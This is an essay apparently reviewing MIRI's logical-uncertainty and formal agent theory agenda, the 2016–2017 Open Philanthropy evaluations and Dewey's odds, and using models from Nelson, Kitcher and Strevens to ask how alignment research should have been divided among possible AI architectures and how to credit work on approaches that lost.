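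MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for writing down and manipulating claims such as "this program outputs 7", not because it predicted that AI would run on formal logic. Soares wrote in 2016 that practical advanced systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He expected any general AI to face questions that it lacked the time to settle by deduction, and he thought a theory of how to handle such questions would make the AI's reasoning easier to understand.

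Soares also hoped to influence which kind of AI came first. He thought basic research could cause a shift towards systems whose reasoning people understood in principle, and that this shift could be as large as the one from expert systems, which follow handwritten rules, to deep learning. He suspected that much of his disagreement with MIRI's critics came from different views on whether such a shift was possible and how dangerous it would be to do without one.

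MIRI was betting that its theory would either help people understand whatever AI arrived or change what kind of AI arrived. The success of language models counts against both hopes, in different ways. Soares claimed that the theory would help regardless of architecture, so MIRI can't fully excuse poor results by saying that an unexpected architecture won. If logical induction doesn't end up helping with language models, that is evidence against his claim. A researcher who had promised results only for reinforcement-learning agents could more reasonably blame poor results on bad luck.

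The hope of redirecting the whole field was a long shot even at the time. MIRI had three researchers when Soares wrote his 2015 essay, and deep learning was already attracting large companies. A single idea can sometimes change a field, but MIRI's would have had to give other researchers a reason to abandon methods that were working.

### What reviewers thought in 2016

The most thorough early assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. It wanted the selection weighted towards newer staff, partly to learn whether additional researchers would be productive. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

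Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Each of four papers was reviewed in detail by two of them. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet written up. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, reviewed it, after MIRI had presented it to them.

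The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce about as much as all of it together in one to three years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research.

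The advisers also strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The advisers were not predicting that this would happen, but four years before GPT-3 they had identified it as the case in which the research would be least useful.

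One reviewer thought that MIRI was proving the wrong kind of theorem, because a system with excellent long-run guarantees may still be confidently wrong today, and one that misses some mathematical pattern can be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The reviewer preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects ordinary Q-learning's tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out and does so in systems that people can run. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but thought machine-learning researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI could contribute more elsewhere.

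Another reviewer expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb, not proofs, and doubted that it would run into the logical difficulties that MIRI studied. Soares replied that a rule of thumb that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either. That is a fair reply, but he also accepted that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't face the same obstacles as formal proof, since people mostly manage to trust their own reasoning without having solved the problem.

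Soares had written down his expectations before the reviews came in, which makes it possible to compare them with the results. These are the probabilities he gave for the external reviewers' opinions:

| Paper | Good | Indifferent | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer was unexcited by the problem, and another was "not extremely impressed" |
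| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found problems in the proofs, and another thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The reviewer suggested that relatively few computer scientists could have done it |

He predicted the general tone of the reviews well. He had thought it quite unlikely that anyone would call the second paper's result incorrect, but one reviewer said its proofs failed to establish the result, though they could probably be repaired. MIRI published clarifications. He had given the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good review.

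MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the work was good, because they lacked the time to understand why it mattered. If so, the reviews were only weak evidence against the work. But this defence left the funder with little basis for judging the work except MIRI's own confidence. Soares admitted that MIRI often relied on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to explain.

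In its public response, MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable. It added that the two papers the reviewers thought unimportant, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, had led directly to logical induction. The papers described two methods that didn't initially fit together, and Soares had said beforehand that the relationship between them was the interesting thing. Reviewers who judged each paper separately were likely to miss this.

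Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for the following year. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave money at all partly because it doubted its own assessment, since few qualified people had studied the subject. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also wanted to support a wider range of approaches and to recognise that MIRI had written in depth since 2001 about how to give AI the right values.

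### Dewey's odds

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own estimates of how likely highly reliable agent design was to help with alignment. For the earlier review, he had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. He gave the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI when advanced AI first became possible, if it reached a high level of maturity and researchers did relatively little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% to account for the possibility that other alignment research would make the theory unnecessary.

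Dewey was doubtful mainly because he could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest precedent was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal agent. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that it inspired them, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was promising. Soares answered that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that Bayesian probability theory was a better example of basic theory proving useful in machine learning.

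Most AI researchers were also unenthusiastic about the work, including some whom Dewey considered very thoughtful about safety. He took this as evidence against the work, but not conclusive evidence. He believed MIRI's decision theory work was a significant advance in philosophy, yet it had fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He attributed this to social and communication problems, which could also have reduced support for the rest of MIRI's research.

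Finally, he thought it was more promising to train AI systems directly to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of, an idea drawn largely from Christiano's writing. This approach fitted existing machine learning, so he would have been very surprised if it couldn't be applied to early advanced AI. Developers later trained language models in a similar way, using human examples and preferences.

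Soares thought delaying theory could be harmful because early design choices are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws more than 40 years later. This example shows that a small choice can have lasting consequences, but not that a theory of ideal reasoning would reveal which choices matter.

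Dewey's 10% is easy to misread as the chance that funding MIRI would pay off. It assumes that the theory has already matured, and he gave no probability for that. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance was 20%, and that immature theory would be useless. Then

$$P(\text{helps}) = P(\text{mature}) \times P(\text{helps} \mid \text{mature}) = 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

A 2% chance of success could still justify spending a modest amount on formal agent theory if the possible benefit was very large, but it is a poor basis for saying that most of the field should have worked on it.

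Dewey still wanted to support some of this research. Other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, so his money could make more difference if the theory proved important, and MIRI could use extra funds immediately. He also respected MIRI's staff enough to think it would be a mistake to give their views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own. But this research did less than other safety work to attract people with machine-learning skills. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether its approach would work, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Sceptics of the agenda could still recommend the organisation. In late 2016, *MIRI update and fundraising case* had cited favourable evaluations by Dewey and Nick Beckstead, the lead investigator for the critical review.

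In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was close to the annual sum it had decided against in 2016. By then it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. It had also made several other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

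The new review supported MIRI's claim that the criticised papers had been steps towards something better. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical about the value of the research as a whole, but now had a stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The grant came before GPT, so hindsight about language models cannot explain either this change of mind or the remaining scepticism.

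### MIRI's hedge and its later change of direction

MIRI had already started to hedge by May 2016, when it announced that half its team would spend most of at least the next year on a second agenda, for the case where methods like those of the time led to general AI. MIRI had taken no position on this in its original agenda. It gave recent progress in deep learning as the reason for the new work.

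*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes eight problems for this agenda. One is how to build a learning system that can detect when its training examples leave a question open and ask for help. The paper illustrates the problem with an old story about a network that appeared to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

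Some of the other problems now sound like descriptions of work on language models. One was how to train a system to imitate people at complicated tasks, and MIRI's announcement gave the example of answering questions in ordinary language. Another was how to make a system report on its own work so that a person can judge it properly. If a system writes a story, the reader may need help finding out whether it is plagiarized. By 2016, MIRI had therefore identified useful questions about systems like today's, though it had not predicted that such systems would come first.

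In August 2016 Soares wrote in a strategy update for MIRI that he expected "modest progress" on these problems. But in 2017 MIRI began other projects, most of which it kept private, and these were its largest focus for the next few years. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares on the research that had excited him most. He and his colleagues had been looking for practical foundations for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the process of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks.

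This was a riskier choice than the 2014 agenda. By the end of 2018, reinforcement learning and text prediction were the two leading named candidates, and researchers trained the main examples of both with gradient descent. MIRI's leaders avoided it because they doubted that anyone could make such systems safe. But even if they were right about the danger, the new foundations would have helped only if MIRI developed them in time and persuaded AI companies to use them.

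Soares wrote in December 2020 that the project had "largely failed", meaning he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly given how soon they thought general AI might arrive.

This verdict covers the private research that began in 2017, so it isn't MIRI's judgement on logical induction or the 2014 agenda. The same update still listed formal theory, such as infra-Bayesianism, among MIRI's most interesting public work. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

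MIRI's leaders seem to have decided that alignment was too hard to solve in the time available. They didn't conclude that they should have studied language models instead, and in 2020 they were still pessimistic about most of the alternatives that other alignment researchers had proposed. According to a footnote quoted in a comment on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky think people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment.

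### What critics knew before the outcome

The architecture of advanced AI was very uncertain in 2014, so it was sensible to work on theory meant to apply to any design. MIRI also couldn't know whether logical uncertainty was solvable in principle, and it made more progress than its critics expected.

The success of deep learning has reduced the value of this research, but that alone doesn't mean the original odds were wrong. Dewey wrote that much of his confidence that the theory would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the systems of 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that he thought a resemblance was 50% likely, and gave mature theory a 3% chance of helping in that case and a 17% chance otherwise. His overall estimate would be 10%. Once it was clear that advanced AI did resemble those systems, the estimate would fall to 3%, although 10% had been correct beforehand.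 A critic who then said the theory never had more than a 3% chance would be judging the original odds by evidence that came later.

Other criticisms do not rely on hindsight. By 2017 reviewers and funders had said that long-run guarantees reveal little about how a system behaves today, that similar theories had no record of making AI safer, and that the work was a poor fit for deep learning. These were good arguments at the time, and would have been even if reinforcement-learning agents had come before language models. Later criticism of MIRI often repeats them, and the success of language models has made them more persuasive.

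Formal agent theory was a reasonable bet for a small group of researchers with about $2 million a year. Soares went too far in claiming that it would be useful whatever the AI's architecture, because he supported this mainly with famous successes. According to Dewey, MIRI's leaders also thought that a catastrophe was very likely without major progress on this theory, and that other alignment research was very unlikely to make up for the lack of it. He had many conversations with them but often came away without a clear statement of why they believed this. Their intuitions were enough to justify their own work on the theory, but other researchers needed an argument they could check before giving up on alternatives.

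## How should a field divide its effort when the winning approach is unknown?

Any one alignment researcher had good reason to study reinforcement-learning agents in 2016, but it would have been a mistake for all of them to do so. Economists and philosophers had by then worked for decades on how to divide research effort, so it is fair to judge early alignment research by their answers.

### Paying for several prototypes

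Nelson (1961), in *Uncertainty, learning, and the economics of parallel research and development efforts*, imagined an air force that wants a new fighter aircraft but can't tell in advance which design is best. In Scherer's (2011) account of the example, in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and finish only one, choosing a good design if it has one.

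The table shows the average results that follow from these figures. The last column adds $1 million for each month, the cost of delay that Nelson assumed.

| Prototypes | Development cost | Months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 | $148.0 million |
| Two | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $138.8 million |
| Three | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $137.3 million |
| Four | $96.5 million | 43.9 | $140.4 million |

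A second prototype lowers the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%, which saves more than the prototype costs. When delay is also taken into account, three prototypes are best, even though the air force will abandon two of them. Nelson concluded, in a passage that Scherer quotes, that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that parallel projects make most sense when people want a large technical advance, are very unsure which option is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Alignment research in 2015 met these conditions fairly well. Nobody knew which kind of AI would come first, and employing a few researchers cost very little compared with developing a general AI.

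The atomic bomb is the most famous real example of parallel research. American officials initially supported five ways of producing the material for it, at an estimated $100 million each. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. Eleven months later officials cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable, and the material for the Hiroshima bomb came from gaseous diffusion combined with electromagnetic separation. Scherer notes that the methods' rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. One famous success is weak evidence of how often parallel research succeeds, but it shows that expert rankings can be unstable even when the experts are close to the work.

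Scherer objected that Nelson compared only plans in which all the prototypes start together. The air force could also build them one at a time and stop at the first good design. Building at most three this way costs $80.4 million on average, less than any plan in the table, but takes 65.7 months. The main benefit of parallel work is therefore that it saves time.

In Nelson's example, the air force learns from the prototypes which design is best and then picks it. Alignment researchers, by contrast, learn little from their own work about which kind of AI will come first, and other people largely make that choice. They spread their effort for a different reason, so that some useful work exists whichever kind arrives.

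### When everyone picks the better method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess and build models out of something like toy construction pieces. They all agree that any one person is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building could have worked, so they still haven't found the structure.

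To find a better division, Kitcher supposed that if *n* people use a method, the chance that it delivers the answer is $p(1-e^{-kn})$. Here $p$ is the chance it would have with unlimited people, and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. If there are $N$ people and two methods, and at most one method can succeed, the best number to put on the first is

$$n = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2k}$$

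Suppose a field has 100 chemists, and X-rays have a 50% chance of being the method that works while model-building has a 30% chance. If $k$ is 0.1, about 53 chemists should use X-rays and 47 should build models, which gives a 79% chance of success. If all 100 used X-rays, the chance would be 50%. The best split is nearly even because the fiftieth person on either method adds almost nothing. But if $k$ is only 0.005, even 100 people using X-rays would reach just 39% of that method's maximum chance of success, so everyone should use them. The best split therefore depends on both the odds of each method and how soon extra people stop being useful.

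Kitcher then asked how scientists might reach a good division if nobody is in charge. Suppose they care only about winning a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. With $k$ at 0.1, crowding into one method lowers each chemist's chance of the prize, so they switch methods until about 63 use X-rays and 37 build models. The chance of success is again about 79%. As a group, these selfish chemists are much more likely to succeed than chemists who each follow the most promising method.

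This can fail if a method needs a critical mass of people before it produces anything. The first person to leave the popular method gains nothing by switching, so everyone may stay with it. Kitcher's remedy was laboratory directors who can move a group together.

The main objection to Kitcher's model is that real scientists don't know enough to behave this way. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same maximum chance of success, one of which needed more people to reach it. Scientists who could see everyone else's choices divided themselves well. When each could see only about a third of the others, most joined the easier project, and when each could see fewer than about one in eight, all of them did. They thought the easier project was short of people because they couldn't see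 everyone working on it.

Muldoon and Weisberg also gave the scientists different beliefs about how hard the projects were. The beliefs were right on average, but up to about 12% of the scientists still ended up on the wrong project. Usually too many chose the easier one. In a community of only 50, about 17% instead moved from the easier project to the harder one.

Alignment was probably small enough in 2015 for most researchers to find out what the others were doing, and Muldoon and Weisberg accept that this can happen in small specialties. Disagreement about each approach's odds of success was the bigger problem. After many hours of discussion, MIRI's leaders and Daniel Dewey still gave very different estimates of how useful formal agent theory would be. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that such estimates can only be subjective bets, since a method either can work or can't. We can still judge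 those bets by what was known at the time, but reasonable people could have wanted quite different divisions of the field.

Other models rely less on shared estimates. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) describes a simulation in which "mavericks" made followers more productive, so a mixture of the two was often best. Later researchers found programming errors in that model. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) adds that a good division also depends on institutions inside and outside science. In alignment, these institutions were mostly a few funders and companies. A funder who could see the whole field had more power to fill a gap than any researcher in it.

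### A simple model of alignment research

Suppose that exactly one approach will produce the first very capable general AI, and that only alignment work on this approach will be useful. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of the number of researchers adds the same benefit. Going from 10 people to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. If approach $i$ has probability $p_i$ of winning and $n_i$ people work on it, the expected value of the field's work is

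$$V = \sum_i p_i \ln n_i$$

One more person on approach $i$ adds about $p_i/n_i$, where $p_i$ is the approach's probability of winning and $n_i$ is the number of people working on it. If this figure were higher for one approach than for another, the field could gain by moving someone from the second to the first. The figure is therefore the same for every approach in the best division, so each approach's share of the researchers equals its probability of winning. Kitcher's prize-seekers end up with nearly the same division, because $p_i/n_i$ is also roughly each person's chance of getting the prize when both methods have plenty of people.

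Take three approaches with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. The best division puts 50%, 30% and 20% of the researchers on them. There is a 50% chance that half the researchers are on the winning approach, a 30% chance that three-tenths are, and a 20% chance that a fifth are. The average is

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$$

So on average, 62% of the effort in this perfectly run field goes to approaches that lose, and one time in five the figure is 80%. Most alignment researchers before 2018 worked on something other than language models, which is therefore weak evidence that the field was badly run. Putting everyone on the favourite would raise the average share of effort on the winner from 38% to 50%, but half the time nobody would have prepared for the AI that arrived.

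The model also helps a new researcher choose between approaches. Suppose 60 people work on an approach with a 50% chance and five work on an approach with a 10% chance. The next person would add 0.5/60, or about 0.008, on the first and 0.1/5, or 0.02, on the second. They should join the second even though they expect it to lose, and so should others until about 12 people work on it. So a researcher in 2016 could have had good reason to study language models even if they thought agents were several times more likely to come first.

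Small mistakes in the division do little harm. If a field divides its people in shares $q_i$ instead of $p_i$, it loses

$$L = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is as bad as losing a fraction $1-e^{-L}$ of all its researchers. A field that split its people equally among the three approaches would lose as much as if it had divided them perfectly but had 7% fewer. Nobody in 2015 could have estimated the odds to within a few points, and under this model they didn't need to.

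### What the model leaves out

The example's most important omission is work that serves several kinds of AI. If the next researcher's work were fully useful for both approaches, it would add 0.008 + 0.02 = 0.028, more than specialising in either. If it were only half as useful for each, it would add 0.014, more than joining the crowded approach but less than joining the neglected one. Learning from human preferences was this kind of work, so a count of papers about agents understates how much the field had prepared for language models.

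Work on one approach may also matter more than work on another. Alignment research adds nothing if a kind of AI would be safe without it or could never be made safe. To allow for this, a field should multiply each approach's probability of winning by how much another doubling of research on it would improve the result if it won. Suppose agents have a 40% chance and text prediction 8%, and the field is dividing its researchers between only these two. On probability alone, text prediction gets a sixth of the researchers. If research on agents would do three times as much good, text prediction gets only about 6%. Many people before 2018 thought that systems that act were more dangerous than systems that predict, so they could defend giving text prediction a smaller share on these grounds.

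The model treats the odds as fixed, although research can change them. MIRI hoped that its theory would lead people to build a different kind of AI. Alignment work that makes a system follow instructions also makes it easier to sell, which may speed up its development. To account for this, a field might avoid helping a dangerous approach, or put extra people on whichever approach looked easiest to make safe.

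Finally, the logarithm in the formula makes leaving an approach with no researchers infinitely bad, however unlikely the approach is to succeed. In reality, other people usually do some useful work on it for their own reasons. Suppose alignment has 50 researchers, text prediction has a 10% chance of being the winning approach, and outside companies already do as much useful work on it as three full-time people. The total is then 53, text prediction should get 5.3, and the alignment field has to supply only 2.3. The same consideration led Dewey to favour work that others would neglect.

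A small field may also do better to leave an unlikely approach alone than to put one isolated person on it, because an approach can need a critical mass of people to make much progress. In Kitcher's second formula, the fraction of a method's potential that people achieve is $3x^2-2x^3$, where $x$ is the number of people divided by the number the method can fully use. If that number is 20, ten people achieve half the potential and one person achieves less than 1%.

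### Should alignment researchers have waited?

A field can also hold back its people and money until it knows more. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord discussed this choice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which covers work on preventing human extinction and comparable disasters. He compared looking ahead to being nearsighted, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help.

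Ord described someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and may then find that a different part of the problem was more important, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway. He thought nobody could blame her for failing to see the future, but people could blame her for leaving herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck". This criticism is about her process, so it would apply even if she happened to pick the right problem.

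Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Some other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction is more useful before people have spent years going that way. Growing the field early also helps, because an hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also mentioned research that requires a long sequence of steps, though he was least sure how much this mattered.

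Ord's factor of ten may be too high for research on agents. Christiano later argued that there is a limit on how much researchers gain by waiting to learn the right design. The limit is one divided by the probability of the most likely design, so it reaches ten only if that probability is 10% or less. If agents are the most likely design, with a 40% chance, the limit is 2.5. But Ord's factor also accounted for the chance that AI wasn't the most important risk, that others would do the work, and that later tools would make it easier.

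The case for waiting also depends on how much time is left. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on an expert poll from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median among the most cited researchers was 2050. Even without knowing about GPT-3, people in 2014 could see that a median of 2040 left a real chance of a much earlier date, and that if AI came early, there would be no time left for the postponed work.

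Ord made exceptions for early research that shows which parts of a problem matter, gives the subject academic credibility, or attracts people and money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* arguably did all three, since it turned a vague worry into a list of experiments that machine-learning researchers could run. Several people who worked on human preferences soon applied that experience to text. These benefits depended less on which kind of AI came first, but they required other people to see the work. MIRI therefore gave up much of this value when it kept most of its new research private after 2017.

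Ord's argument also suggests how to prepare for approaches that nobody has invented yet. Between 2012 and 2015, a reasonable person might have given these and the other less prominent approaches a combined 60–80% chance of including the winning one. Nobody can study an unknown method directly, but a funder could save money, train people who could switch subjects, or pay for theory meant to apply to any design. MIRI's agenda is theory of this kind, which is a better reason to include it in the portfolio than any prediction about the form AI would take.

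### Was the actual portfolio too narrow?

Critics can fairly object that almost nobody in alignment studied language models before 2018. The field's best-known technical work from 2014 to 2017 included both of MIRI's agendas, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the gridworlds, and none of it took language models as its main subject. The question is whether the evidence at the time already called for giving them a small share of the field's effort.

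The odds reconstructed earlier for text prediction were 2–10% before 2016, 3–12% in 2016 and 2017, and 10–25% in 2018. If the field had, say, the equivalent of 50 full-time researchers throughout, then under the simple model one to five of them should work on language models before 2016, about two to six in 2016 and 2017, and five to twelve in 2018. If no one could usefully prepare for the unknown methods, the share set aside for them would go to the known approaches, and these numbers would be higher.

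The table shows how much the field lost because of the gap, assuming that text prediction got 1% of the researchers and that the field divided the rest in the right proportions. Losses are in the same units as before, so a 4% loss is as bad as having 4% fewer researchers.

| Chance of text prediction | Cost as judged beforehand | Cost once text prediction has won |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 80% |
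| 10% | 13% | 90% |
| 20% | 35% | 95% |

In the first row, the field had one person per hundred working on text prediction, the approach that won, when it should have had five. Given the odds in 2015, this was a minor error, because text prediction was unlikely to win. Someone who looks only at the last column will think this and every other case was a disastrous mistake. By 2018 the same neglect would have been a serious error whether or not text prediction went on to win.

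Researchers who worked on agents before 2018 also had two defences that this table leaves out. First, some of their work carried over to language models. If ten people were developing methods for agents, and that work was half as useful for language models as working on them directly, it was equivalent to having five people work on language models. Second, language models were weak at the time, so fewer experiments on them were worth running.

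By mid-2017, the weakness of text predictors was a much poorer excuse for not studying them. OpenAI had found the sentiment neuron using only four graphics processors, and the method for learning from human preferences had been published. A couple of alignment researchers could have looked for other things a text predictor had learned about the people whose writing it imitated, or tried to train one from human judgements. The results would probably have been crude, but they might have revealed sooner the problems with human judgements of text that Ziegler and colleagues ran into in 2019.

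Critics should apply the same standard to approaches that lost. One could have argued that several approaches in the 2012–2013 poll, such as whole brain emulation, were about as likely to succeed as text prediction. If each deserved two or three people in 2015, a field of 50 would have been split into many groups, most of them perhaps too small to be useful. A critic who objects only to the lack of language-model researchers is using the outcome to choose which gap to criticize.

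With these allowances, having one or two people work on language models before 2016 would have been a sensible hedge, though having none was excusable in such a small field. The field should have had a few people working on them by the second half of 2017, and should have moved a substantial group to them during 2018. Most of the responsibility for the shortfall lies with the funders and research leaders who could have moved several people at once, because a researcher who switched alone might have achieved very little.

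## What credit is due to research that would have mattered had another kind of AI won?

When researchers divide their effort sensibly among several kinds of AI, most of them will usually be working on kinds that lose. Fewer people will agree to do such work next time if those researchers get no credit, but if they get full credit whatever happens, they have little reason to choose their topics carefully.

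One could credit research for its realised value, which is what it achieved, or for its expected value, which is its possible achievements weighted by their probabilities beforehand. One could also credit it for its intended-world value, which is the value it would have had if the AI its authors were preparing for had arrived.

### Three teams, three rankings

Suppose three teams each do alignment research for a different architecture. Exactly one architecture will win, and a team's results are useful only if its architecture wins.

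| Team | Chance that its architecture wins | Intended-world value | Expected value | Realised value if architecture A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 30% | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 50 | 5 | 0 |

If architecture A wins, team A has the most realised value and the other two teams have none. Team B has the highest expected value, followed by A and then C. Team C has the highest intended-world value, followed by B and then A. Three judges could therefore agree on every number in the table and each give the most credit to a different team.

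Judges who use expected value have to estimate the odds, and hindsight bias can distort their estimates. If they remember the chances as 80%, 15% and 5%, the expected values become 8, 4.5 and 2.5, and team A moves to first place.

The rules also give researchers different reasons to choose a topic. Intended-world value is the worst of them for rewarding researchers, because it ignores how likely the intended world was. Everyone would want to join team C or, better still, prepare for an architecture that had a one-in-a-million chance of winning but would make their work worth 1,000 units if it won. The expected value of that work is a thousandth of a unit. But intended-world value is useful for measuring how good the work was, apart from how well the team chose its topic.

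Paying for realised value looks unfair to teams B and C, but researchers who cared only about their average payment would make the same choices as under the expected-value rule. Before the outcome, team B has a 30% chance of being paid 30 units, which is worth 9 on average, and teams A and C can expect 6 and 5. Paying for realised value also means that nobody would have to estimate the odds afterwards.

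That works only if the payment grows with the value of the result. If the winners get a fixed prize of 20 units, team A can expect 12, team B 6 and team C 2, and people will prefer team A's topic unless it is already crowded. Also, to a researcher with rent to pay, four times the money may be only twice as useful, so that a payment is worth its square root. Team A's prospects are then worth about 1.9, team B's 1.6 and team C's 0.7, so this researcher chooses team A even when the payments match the value of the work.

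### When only the winner gets the prize

Scientists have long worked under a harsh version of the realised-value rule, known as the priority rule. The first person to make a discovery gets the prestige, and everyone else who was working towards it gets little or nothing, regardless of effort or talent.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defended the rule, arguing that it can divide scientists efficiently among research programmes, especially when a second success adds little to the first. The hope of prestige draws some people away from the most crowded programme, as it does Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists.

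Strevens was writing about scientists racing towards the same goal. But alignment researchers who studied agents could have solved their problem before anyone else and still have produced nothing useful, because companies built language models instead. A weaker form of his argument still gives a reason to think that people will sometimes work on an unlikely architecture, even if only the winners get credit.

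His critics doubt that the priority rule works so well even in ordinary science. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that his defence assumes other scientists could repeat the rewarded findings. Leo Tiokhin, a researcher quoted in ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021), warned that rewards for being first may tempt scientists to sacrifice quality.

Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that prestige depends on how news travels. One of their examples is a computer model of segregation that James Sakoda published one issue before Thomas Schelling published a simpler special case of it in the same journal. People call it the Schelling model. Rubin and Schneider simulated communities of 100 scientists in which two people independently make the same discovery and everyone else credits whichever discoverer they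 hear about first. When one of two equally able social groups had joined the community earlier, its members won 42.3% of these contests against the newer group and lost 16.7%, with the rest tied.

Rubin and Schneider then let simulated newcomers choose between two research programmes, based partly on how often people like them had received credit in each. The community started at the best division, with 70 scientists on the stronger programme and 30 on the weaker, but soon moved well away from it.

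The size of the loss depends on which programme draws too many people. By their formulas, the best division of the 100 people gives a 92% chance that at least one programme succeeds. Putting everyone on the stronger programme would give 91%, while putting everyone on the weaker one would give 67%. The example therefore shows that scientists can respond to credit in a way Strevens did not allow for, but not that the loss is usually large.

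Scientists who lose a race do better than the priority rule suggests. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* describes research by Hill and Stein, who found that scooped papers received 21% fewer citations in their first five years but were only 2.6% less likely to be published. They also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who on average put their chance of being scooped at 27%, when the true figure was 3%. People choose topics based on the risks they believe they face, so a field may need to both credit sound work on a losing approach and tell its members that it will.

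### Paying for bets that will probably fail

A funder can relieve researchers of the risk by paying them in advance. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He considered them equally promising because both would prevent 500 deaths on average.

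Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's investment in farming research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that such a list might suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember the bets that succeeded. But he argued that there were few comparably prominent philanthropists, so there could not be all that many forgotten failures behind each success.

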